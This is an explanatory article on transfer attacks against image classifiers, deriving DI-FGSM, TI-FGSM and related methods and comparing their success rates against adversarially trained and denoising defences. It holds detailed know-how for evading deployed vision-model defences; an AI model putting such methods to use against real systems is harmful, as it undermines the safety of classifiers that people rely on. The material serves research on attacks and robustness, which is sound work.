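# Transfer attacks DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, and how they compare with query-based black-box attacks on vision models

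## Two ways to attack a model one cannot see inside

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a standard illustration from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for the eye to notice, it labelled the same photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

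An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate such a change directly, but one without a copy has two options. A transfer attack builds the altered image on another model and relies on it to fool the target classifier as well. This often works because models with different architectures and training data tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples, a property known as transferability. A query attack sends the target classifier many trial images and uses its outputs to improve them step by step.

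To compare attacks, researchers usually measure the change to an image by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the early transfer experiments mostly set ε at 15 or 16, about 6% of that range. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image by up to ε at once.

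Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can affect a model's output so much. Suppose the model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with n, so it is greater for larger images.

The ℓ∞ limit is a research convention, and a real attacker can also rotate an image or cover part of it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use the limit as a standard test but state that robustness under it is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

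### What the attacker holds

The target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. A surrogate model is one the attacker has full access to and uses in place of the target to compute gradients. Four settings cover most of the literature.

| Setting | What the attacker holds | What comes back from the target |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's architecture and weights, and so its gradients | Anything the attacker cares to compute |
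| Transfer | One or more surrogates | Nothing |
| Score-based query | Permission to send trial images | Class scores, for every class or for the top few |
| Decision-based query | Permission to send trial images | The predicted label only |

The last three are black-box settings. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by what each assumes about the attacker. Their example of the transfer setting is a malware author who wants to get past a victim's classifier but cannot query it first. Attackers who can query the model have an easier time in principle, but rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion can limit the number of queries. The model may also return only some of its scores. Google's Cloud Vision service uses tens of thousands of labels, and Google has little reason to return a score for each. Yet Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed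 explicitly for an attacker who sees just the top few scores.

The surrogate's training data also affects how well an attack transfers. In the transfer experiments that follow, the surrogate and target were both trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Suya and colleagues note that success can drop significantly when the two models' training data do not overlap. Published transfer rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows a good deal about the target's training data.

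Researchers commonly measure these attacks by success rate or robust accuracy. Success rate is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies, and researchers usually start with images that every model in the test classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It normally counts the whole test set, so a classifier with 78% accuracy on clean images can have a robust accuracy of at most 78%.

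### Three update rules

All the transfer attacks treated here grow out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the true label y less probability. Its gradient ∇J(x, y) records, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. FGSM keeps only the signs and spends the whole budget in one step:

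x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

This is the best possible move if the loss rises in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. For a deep network it generally does not. The iterative version, I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method (BIM), takes T smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))}

Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. With α = ε/T, the steps cannot add up to more than ε, so clipping is not needed to stay within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common white-box attack, is I-FGSM with clipping and a random starting point near the original. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs the clipping.

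Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, starts from g₀ = 0 and repeats two operations:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, puts all gradients on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep at each step. The method reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0. At μ = 1, which is close to the best value in the experiments, g is the unweighted sum of all the rescaled gradients so far.

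An example with three pixel values, (120, 60, 250), shows how FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ. All three attacks use ε = 16, and the two iterative ones take ten steps with α = 1.6. The surrogate's gradient at this point is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), so the signs are plus, minus, plus. FGSM moves to (136, 44, 266) in one step and clips the last value to 255, the maximum. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both move first to (121.6, 58.4, 251.6) and compute a new gradient there, which in this example is (−1, −6, 3).

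I-FGSM uses only the signs of the new gradient, which return the first pixel to 120 and give (120, 56.8, 253.2). MI-FGSM divides the first gradient by 1 and the second by 10, then adds them to get (0.4, −0.8, 0.6). The first pixel therefore keeps rising, to 123.2, and the other two move as before. Without the division, the first entry of the sum would have been −0.5, with its sign set by the second gradient only because that gradient is larger.

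### Stronger on the surrogate, weaker elsewhere

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate, but not necessarily on other models. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built adversarial examples on Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with ε = 15, and tested them on other models. The last column is a defended version of Inception-v3, explained below.

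| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inc-v3ens3 (defended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 8.9% |

I-FGSM fools its surrogate model almost every time, but it fools other models less often than the one-step FGSM does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already reported this pattern in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and suggested that iterative attacks overfit the surrogate's weights. They considered this good news for defenders, because the attacks hardest to resist were also the least likely to transfer.

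How much worse I-FGSM transfers than FGSM depends on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between two copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Of the images that fooled the first copy, 56% of those made by FGSM and 46% of those made by I-FGSM also fooled the second. When they counted every attacked image, the second copy's error rate was 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM. In tests by Dong and colleagues, with ε = 16 and ten steps, I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings of normally trained models and slightly better in the other two.

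Still, overfitting is consistent with most of the evidence. Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten and found that I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data, so an image can overfit to the surrogate. On this account, momentum carries the image past peaks in the loss that exist only on the surrogate. They also found that successive steps of MI-FGSM point in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM. This allows a simpler explanation for the better transfer, which they also mention. Steps in similar directions cancel less, so the total change is larger, and a larger change may transfer better whatever its direction.

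If the surrogate is the training data, more surrogates should help. The usual way to attack several at once is to average their logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities:

l(x) = w₁·l₁(x) + … + w_K·l_K(x), with non-negative weights that sum to 1

The attacker then computes the loss and its gradient from l(x) as if it came from a single model. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack three normally trained models together and fooled a fourth, Inception-v3, 87.9% of the time. Attacking only the best surrogate of the three gave 69.8%. Averaging the models' probabilities gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses 81.9%. But Tramèr and colleagues, who used attacks without momentum against defended models, found an ensemble of three surrogates no stronger than the same surrogates used one at a time.

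### The 2017 competition and the defences it left behind

Many of the targets in later experiments come from a contest that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attacks could not send queries, ε varied between 4 and 16, and the final round used 5,000 images that no team had seen.

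A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM. Its untargeted entry, for which any wrong label counted, scored 78%, and its targeted entry, which had to produce one chosen wrong label, scored 40%. The untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight surrogate models. One of these was a defended model that Tramèr's group had published during the contest, and most of the final defences were built on it. The 78% therefore partly reflects success against models closely related to ones the attackers already had.

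Five kinds of defence matter for what follows.

**Adversarial training** mixes adversarial examples, made against the current model, into its training data. Kurakin and colleagues did this on ImageNet with a one-step attack. Accuracy under that kind of attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy under the strongest iterative attack was only 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues attributed much of the apparent gain to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Training on stronger, multi-step attacks makes models more robust but takes much more computation.

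Tramèr and colleagues responded with **ensemble adversarial training**, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other, fixed models so that the model in training cannot lower its loss by weakening the attack. For the Inception-ResNet-v2 network, the highest error rate across a range of transferred attacks was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with one-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the ensemble version. White-box iterative attacks still break these models. Three of them recur as targets: Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Many attack papers call them simply "adversarially trained", which makes them sound more robust than they are.

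**The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD)**, the Tsinghua team's own defence, is a network that predicts the adversarial noise and subtracts it before classification. An ordinary denoiser learns to restore pixels, and the little noise it leaves behind grows from layer to layer of the classifier. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists this effect as error amplification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) instead trains the denoiser to match the classifier's top-level outputs on the clean image. HGD took first place with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but one of the submitted attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%.

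**Random resizing and padding** enlarges each image to a random size and adds a random border of zeros, so a finely tuned perturbation no longer lines up with the network's input. The contest entry applied this step before IncRes-v2ens, averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns and came second with 92.4%.

**JPEG compression** re-encodes the image before classification, which discards fine detail and, ideally, the adversarial noise. Kurakin and colleagues observe in their account of the contest that such clean-up defences can work against an attacker who does not know about them but fail in the white-box case.

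The basic transfer attacks achieved little against these targets. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) ran MI-FGSM with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate and ε = 16. The attack fooled HGD on 6.9% of images, random resizing and padding on 8.7%, IncRes-v2ens on 9.5% and JPEG compression on 20.3%. With four normally trained surrogates, it fooled the first three on 33% to 39% of images and JPEG compression on 68%.

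## DI-FGSM: random resizing and padding at each step

If iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit the surrogate, a method that reduces overfitting in ordinary training might also help the attacker. One such method is data augmentation, in which developers randomly resize, crop or rotate training images so that a network cannot rely on the exact position of every pixel. DI-FGSM, the diverse-inputs attack that Xie and colleagues proposed under the name DI²-FGSM, applies this idea to generating adversarial examples. At each step, it computes the gradient on either the image itself or a randomly resized and padded copy.

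The transformation came from a defence by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017). *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* placed random resizing and padding in front of a classifier, and the design took second place in the NIPS contest. DeepFool and C&W, two iterative attacks that look for very small changes, both cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%. With the random layers added, accuracy on the same images was 98.3% for DeepFool and 96.9% for C&W. The layers helped less against one-step FGSM, where accuracy at ε = 10 rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%. The group later moved the transformation into the attack, reasoning that if a slight shift can undo an adversarial example, the shifted copy is a hard case that the attacker can learn from.

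### One iteration

The published settings assume an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the standard input of the Inception networks. One iteration of DI-FGSM runs as follows:

1. With probability p, transform the current image xₜ as in steps 2 and 3. Otherwise go straight to step 4.
2. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 329 and resize the image to r by r pixels.
3. Place the resized image at a random position in a frame of 330 by 330 pixels and fill the rest with zeros.
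4. Feed the result to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ.
5. Move every pixel value of xₜ by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip to the budget.

In symbols, with T standing for the random resizing and padding:

T(x; p) = T(x) with probability p, and x with probability 1 − p

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇J(T(xₜ; p), y))}

If p = 0, then T(xₜ; p) is always xₜ and the update is exactly that of I-FGSM. The version with momentum, M-DI²-FGSM, puts the same gradient into the running sum of MI-FGSM:

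gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(T(xₜ; p), y) / ‖∇J(T(xₜ; p), y)‖₁

It reduces to MI-FGSM at p = 0 and to DI-FGSM at μ = 0.

The surrogate receives the transformed image, but the attack changes the original, so the gradient has to pass back through the padding and the resizing. *attack.py*, the program that Xie and colleagues released, resizes by copying the nearest pixel. For example, a row of three pixels (a, b, c) might grow to four, (a, a, b, c), with one zero of padding on the right. If the loss has gradients of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 at these five positions, the gradients at the two copies of a sum to −0.3, so the attack lowers a. It raises b and c because their gradients are positive. The 0.3 is dropped because no pixel of the original lies in the padding. The transformation changes a full-sized image only modestly. At r = 314, 15 of the 299 rows and 15 of the 299 columns appear twice, and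 the padding shifts the picture by at most 16 pixels.

How many patterns can the transformation produce? An image of size r leaves 330 − r spare pixels in each direction, so it fits at 331 − r vertical offsets and as many horizontal ones. If the attack may use every offset that fits, the total over all sizes is

32² + 31² + … + 2² = 11,439

The defence padded to 331 pixels, which allowed slightly more patterns, 12,528. An attack samples very few of these patterns. At ε = 15 the released program takes 18 steps, and with p = 0.5 about nine of them use a transformed image. The patterns are not equally likely, because the program draws the size first. The 1,024 positions of the smallest size therefore have the same probability in total as the four positions of the largest.

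The program also differs from the published description in three small ways. Its random-number function never returns the highest offset, so the resized image never touches the bottom or right edge of the frame, and the number of possible patterns falls to 10,416. Its pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the zeros that pad the border are mid-grey, not black. It draws one pattern for each batch of ten images. An implementation based on the paper alone will probably differ from the program on all three points.

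### One draw per step or an average over many

DI-FGSM resembles an earlier technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random transformations at every step. According to Xie and colleagues, EOT differs in that it mainly addresses the white-box setting, aims for examples that stay adversarial when transformed, and uses an average where DI-FGSM uses a single random transformation. Averaging over 30 transformations takes 30 gradient computations per step, while DI-FGSM takes one, the same as I-FGSM.

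Using a single random draw per step gives a noisier gradient direction than averaging over several. Momentum partly compensates, since M-DI²-FGSM adds together the gradients from successive draws, although each gradient is computed on a slightly different image.

Kurakin and colleagues report that Sangxia Huang's entry in the NIPS contest had already averaged the gradient over a few random projective transformations, which can tilt, stretch or shift the image. The entry attacked an ensemble of surrogates and came second with 77.7%, half a point behind the winning MI-FGSM entry. It was also more consistent across defences, with a lowest success rate of 34.1% against any one defence, compared with 13.6% for the winner. The two entries used different surrogates, so the transformations may not account for all of this difference. Huang dropped the transformations for the targeted track because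 they severely reduced success even on the surrogates.

### Transfer from a single surrogate

Xie and colleagues tested their attack on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They set ε = 15, α = 1, μ = 1 and p = 0.5. The seven networks were four normally trained ones (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and the 152-layer ResNet-152) and the three ensemble adversarially trained ones. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates on the other six were:

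| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| DI-FGSM | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 7.0% |

On Inception-v4, random resizing alone adds 20.7 points to I-FGSM, and momentum alone adds 21.8. Together they add 49.1 points, more than the 42.5-point sum of their separate gains. This fits the DI-FGSM paper's explanation that momentum and diverse inputs reduce overfitting in different ways. If both corrected the same fault, we would expect the combined gain to be smaller than the sum.

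The ensemble adversarially trained models resist much better. Even the combined attack fools them on only 7% to 14% of images, and DI-FGSM without momentum does worse on them than one-step FGSM, which reached 8.0% on Inc-v3ens3. The choice of surrogate matters a good deal. With ResNet-152 instead of Inception-v3, M-DI²-FGSM fooled the three defended models on 35.2%, 29.4% and 19.0% of images, and Inception-v4 on 76.5%.

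Random resizing and padding only slightly reduce the attack's success rate on the surrogate. DI-FGSM still fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% of images, and the largest drop among the four surrogates was about two percentage points.

The transformation also improves transfer without sign-based updates. When Xie and colleagues added it to C&W, transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 5.7% to 16.8% on 1,000 images. Resizing with padding transferred best of the transformations they tried in DI-FGSM, which included rotation and flipping.

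### Several surrogates at once

A stronger attack used the averaged logits of six of the seven networks, with the seventh as the target. Each network was the target in turn.

| Attack | Target Inception-v3 | Target Inc-v3ens3 | Target IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 43.7% | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| DI-FGSM | 69.9% | 36.3% | 30.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 71.4% | 22.8% | 15.8% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 80.7% | 44.6% | 39.4% |

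With several surrogates, diverse inputs help more than momentum against defended targets, the reverse of the single-surrogate result. But whenever one of the three ensemble adversarially trained networks was the target, the surrogates now included the other two. These figures therefore give no reason to expect 40% from an attacker with only normally trained surrogates.

With six surrogates, DI-FGSM's loss of white-box strength becomes visible. In the run that held out Inception-v3 as the target, I-FGSM fooled the combined surrogates on 96.6% of images and DI-FGSM on 88.9%. With momentum, the rates were 96.9% and 90.1%. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of fooling six networks at once. The trade is worthwhile for someone who cares only about an unseen target, since success on Inception-v3 rose by 26 points in the same run.

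### Probability, iterations and step size

The authors varied three settings, always with the six-network ensembles and ε = 15.

As p, the probability of transforming the input at each step, increases from 0 to 1, attack success rises on the unseen target and falls on the surrogates. The first small increase gives the best trade-off, because it improves transfer significantly and reduces success on the surrogates only slightly. "Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" recommends p = 1 when the target is unlike any network the attacker has, and a moderate p when the targets may include some of the surrogates.

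That advice came from tests in which most surrogates were normally trained. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) varies only the surrogate and finds that raising p increases transfer from standard surrogates but lowers it from robustly trained ones. On ImageNet, using diverse inputs indiscriminately lowered transfer from the robust surrogate by 10.3%. An attacker or tester who switches to a robust surrogate should therefore also try p = 0.

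The number of iterations ranged from 15 to 31, with α fixed at 1. More iterations improved DI-FGSM's success on both surrogates and unseen targets, whereas I-FGSM transferred less well as the steps increased in tests by Dong's group. This difference is what one would expect if the random transformations prevent overfitting, but the small step size may also contribute. At α = 1, a pixel value needs at least 15 steps in the same direction to use up the budget, so an attack whose signs keep changing can use more of the budget when given extra steps. More iterations also helped M-DI²-FGSM on normally trained targets but not on adversarially trained ones, and its lead over DI-FGSM shrank.

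The step-size experiments used ε/α iterations, where ε is the perturbation budget and α is the step size, so that smaller steps could still reach the edge of the budget. Smaller steps made both DI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM stronger on the surrogates. They did not change how well DI-FGSM transferred, but M-DI²-FGSM transferred somewhat better.

### The competition result

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 73.0% in a reconstruction of the NIPS contest, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM, which had won the contest. Xie and colleagues drew a new ε at random for each batch of images, as the contest had. They attacked the same kind of eight-network ensemble as the winning entry, using ten iterations and p = 0.4.

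The six targets were the contest's top three defences and three of its official baselines. All three baselines were among the eight surrogates.

| Target | Among the surrogates? | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD (1st place) | No | 14.9% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | Its underlying network only | 45.7% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas (3rd) | No | 46.6% | 48.0% | 64.4% |
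| Inc-v3adv | Yes | 97.3% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| IncRes-v2ens | Yes | 95.4% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 98.7% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Average of all six | | 66.4% | 68.1% | 73.0% |

Half of the average therefore measures white-box success, which diverse inputs lower. Over the three defences alone, the mean is 51.4% for M-DI²-FGSM and 35.7% for MI-FGSM, a lead of 15.7 points. So the 73.0% average overstates transfer, and the 6.6-point lead understates what the transformation adds.

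Some of those 15.7 points arise because one defence happens to resemble the attack. The second-placed defence resizes the image to between 310 and 330 pixels and pads it to 331, which is nearly what the attack does at each step. The attacker also had access to the network behind that defence. M-DI²-FGSM gained 24.1 points over MI-FGSM there, its largest gain on any target. Without that defence, the means are 42.2% for M-DI²-FGSM and 30.8% for MI-FGSM.

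The remaining lead is considerable, but it comes from two defences with very different results. M-DI²-FGSM gained 17.8 points against the third-placed entry, by Anil Thomas, which combined JPEG compression with rotation, shifting and zooming. It gained only 5.1 points against HGD, which removes noise with a trained network and does not move the image. Against HGD, the attack worked slightly better without momentum.

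These numbers are also partly due to chance. The winning MI-FGSM attack averaged 64.2% on the same six targets in the official contest results and 66.4% in the reconstruction, and the DI-FGSM paper attributes the difference to the random choice of ε. A gap of a point or two between attacks, such as the one between DI-FGSM and MI-FGSM on the overall average, is no larger than this difference.

### Larger frames and 3D objects

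The original attack stops at 330 pixels because the surrogate's output drifts as the image grows beyond its normal input size, according to *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021). The paper's variant, resized diverse inputs (RDI), shrinks the padded image back to 299 pixels before passing it to the surrogate, so the padded image can be much larger. RDI also transforms the image at every step, so there is no transformation probability p to set.

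Enlarging the frame from 320 to 500 pixels improved transfer only when the attack also smoothed the gradient, as TI-FGSM does. Without smoothing, transfer fell, with or without momentum. With smoothing, momentum and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, RDI raised success against HGD from 38.1% to 48.3%. With four surrogates, RDI averaged 82.7% over six defences, only slightly above the 82.3% of the original transformation. Zou and colleagues raised this average to 90.3% by combining the surrogate's logits for five frame sizes at each step, but this requires five passes through each surrogate instead of one. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also found a large benefit from using several sizes. Average success over 13 models was 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 49.6% with diverse inputs and 68.1% with the multi-size version.

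Object-based diverse input (ODI) replaces flat resizing with a 3D scene. In *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that people recognise a picture printed on a cup or a pillow from many angles. At each step, ODI prints the current image on a randomly chosen object, then renders it with a random camera position, lighting and background. The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient passes back to the flat image just as it does through resizing. The objects are used only to craft the attack, and the attacker delivers only the flat image.

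Byun's group tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with ε = 16, 300 iterations, four surrogates and nine unseen target models for each surrogate. The best earlier combination on each surrogate had an average success rate of 28.3%, compared with 47.0% for ODI combined with a technique that steadies the gradient by sampling around the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this version of ODI took 57 seconds per image, while the earlier combinations took 11 to 14 seconds.

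A comparison that changes only the transformation is more informative. With momentum and gradient smoothing in every case, the results were:

| Transformation | Average over all 36 pairings | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Seconds per image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 12.6% | 10.5% | 2.7 |
| RDI | 20.3% | 32.4% | 2.3 |
| ODI | 37.6% | 67.4% | 6.0 |

ODI nearly doubles the success rate of RDI but takes somewhat less than three times the computing time. Its success depends heavily on the choice of object. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the attack succeeded 64.1% of the time with a pillow alone and 23.5% with a T-shirt alone. The final set of objects was a package, a pillow and a book. Transformations had ruined targeted attacks in Huang's contest entry, but these results show that they help when the attack uses hundreds of iterations and a suitable loss. Attacks on adversarially trained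 models still rarely succeeded. None of the three transformations in the table exceeded 2% on them, and the full version of ODI reached 8.7% at best.

### What the libraries call DI

A software library's version of DI-FGSM may apply a different transformation from the one that Xie and colleagues tested. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, sets the resize rate to 0.9 by default, whereas the original ratio of frame to image is 330/299, or about 1.1. A rate below 1 shrinks the image and then pads it back to its normal size. This keeps the surrogate's input size constant, which suits vision transformers that require a fixed size, but the image loses detail that enlargement would have kept. The library also defaults to ε = 8, steps of 2 and no momentum, so results with its default settings are not comparable with the 63.9% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. Its TI-FGSM class also applies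 random resizing with probability 0.5 unless the user turns it off.

Research comparisons also use different settings. Yuan and colleagues ran the attack with p = 0.7 and gave every method five repetitions per iteration, which makes DI closer to averaging over transformations than to the original single draw. Readers need the resize range, p and the number of draws per step to compare two published DI results, along with the usual ε and list of surrogates.

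## TI-FGSM: smoothing the gradient

Random resizing helps much less against defended targets than against normally trained ones. In a 2019 paper, Dong and colleagues introduced the translation-invariant attack, TI-FGSM, specifically for defended targets. It replaces each entry of the surrogate's gradient with a weighted average of that entry and its neighbours, then takes the sign. The averaging adds almost no computation and works with FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM.

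### From shifted copies to one smoothed gradient

The method starts from an objective that involves no smoothing. The attacker looks for an image whose loss stays high when the whole image moves by a few pixels. Let S_ij(x) be the image x shifted by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, where i and j run from −k to k. Each shift has a weight w_ij, and the weights sum to 1. The attacker then tries to

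maximise Σ w_ij · J(S_ij(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Solving this directly is slow because there are (2k+1)² shifts and each needs its own gradient. For k = 7, each step needs 225 gradients, compared with one for I-FGSM. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) timed a related attack that shifts only the perturbation, not the image. It took 0.07 seconds per image without shifts and 13.07 seconds with every shift of up to six pixels, which requires 169 gradients instead of one.

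Dong and colleagues reduce the sum to a single gradient in four steps:

1. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the attacker needs the gradient of J(S_ij(x), y) for every shift.
2. By the chain rule, each of these is the gradient computed at the shifted image and then moved back to line up with the original pixels.
3. If the gradient hardly changes when the image shifts slightly, the gradient at the unshifted image can replace the one at the shifted image in every term.
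4. What remains is a weighted sum of shifted copies of one gradient. This is a convolution, W ∗ ∇J(x, y), in which the kernel W is a grid of 2k+1 by 2k+1 entries holding the weights.

The one-step attack is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x, y))

In the iterative attacks, the smoothed gradient simply takes the place of the ordinary one. TI-DIM, the strongest combination, first resizes and pads the image at random, then computes the gradient, smooths it and adds it to the running sum of MI-FGSM:

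G = W ∗ ∇J(T(xₜ; p), y)

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + G / ‖G‖₁

### How good is the approximation?

Only step 3 is approximate. To check it, Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and plotted the average loss of four networks at each position. The loss changed smoothly, so they concluded that the networks treat an image and its shifted copy almost alike. However, this test measured only the loss, and step 3 is about the gradient.

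This matters because there would be no reason to smooth the gradient if the surrogate's loss never changed under shifts. Every J(S_ij(x), y) would equal J(x, y), so the weighted sum would also be J(x, y) and its gradient would be the ordinary one. Suppose a row of the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −4, 1). If the loss doesn't change under shifts, moving the image one pixel to the right moves the gradient too, giving (0, 3, −1, 2, −4), and step 2 then moves it back. Step 3 instead assumes that the gradient at the shifted image is (3, −1, 2, −4, 1). The two rows have opposite signs at four of the five positions. Real networks are not perfectly translation-invariant, so neither assumption holds exactly. The derivation motivates the kernel but doesn't prove that it works.

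Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, put a bound on the error. They assume that the gradient changes by at most c₁ times the distance between two images, and that the transformed images lie within a distance c₂ of the original on average. The approximate gradient then differs from the exact one by at most c₁c₂. If both gradients have a norm of at least c₃, the cosine of the angle between them is at least

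1 − (c₁c₂)² / (2c₃²)

Once c₁c₂ reaches 2c₃, the bound guarantees only that the cosine is at least −1, which is true of any two vectors. The bound is therefore useful only when shifts change the image very little or the gradient varies slowly. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the common ReLU activation do not strictly meet the first condition.

Liu and Wang avoid the approximation by drawing a few random shifts of the perturbation at each step and averaging the true gradients. Their measurements support the original objective, though not the approximation. Adversarial noise often stopped fooling the surrogate when they moved it a few pixels, and attacks whose noise still fooled the surrogate after more of these shifts tended to transfer better.

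### What smoothing does to the noise

Take the same row, (3, −1, 2, −4, 1), and the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Each new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour, with zeros beyond the ends. The second value, for example, becomes 3/4 − 1/2 + 2/4 = 0.75. The whole row becomes

(1.25, 0.75, −0.25, −1.25, −0.5)

Smoothing changes the gradient's signs from (+, −, +, −, +) to (+, +, −, −, −). With ε = 16, FGSM changes the pixels by (16, −16, 16, −16, 16), while TI-FGSM changes them by (16, 16, −16, −16, −16). Every pixel still moves by the full budget, but neighbouring pixels now tend to move in the same direction.

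Smoothing trades away some of the attack's strength on the surrogate. If the loss were linear, the FGSM step would raise it by (3 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 1)ε = 11ε. The smoothed step would raise it by 3ε, because three of the five pixels move against their own gradient. The drop in strength is much smaller on real images. In tests by Dong and colleagues with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled it on 79.6% of images and TI-FGSM on 75.4%. With ten iterations and momentum, smoothing made no difference on the surrogate.

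### Kernel shape and size

The three kernels that Dong's group tried differ in how fast the weights fall with distance from the centre:

- **Uniform:** every entry is 1/(2k+1)².
- **Linear:** the entry at (i, j) is proportional to (1 − |i|/(k+1)) · (1 − |j|/(k+1)). In one dimension with k = 1, this gives the (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) used above.
- **Gaussian:** the entry is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)).

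With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rates over eight defences were:

| Attack | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-FGSM | 23.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| TI-MI-FGSM | 26.8% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| TI-DIM | 29.8% | 40.0% | 41.1% |

The uniform kernel did worst each time, which makes sense if the attack should still work best on the unshifted image. The other two performed similarly for the iterative attacks, and Dong and colleagues used the Gaussian from then on.

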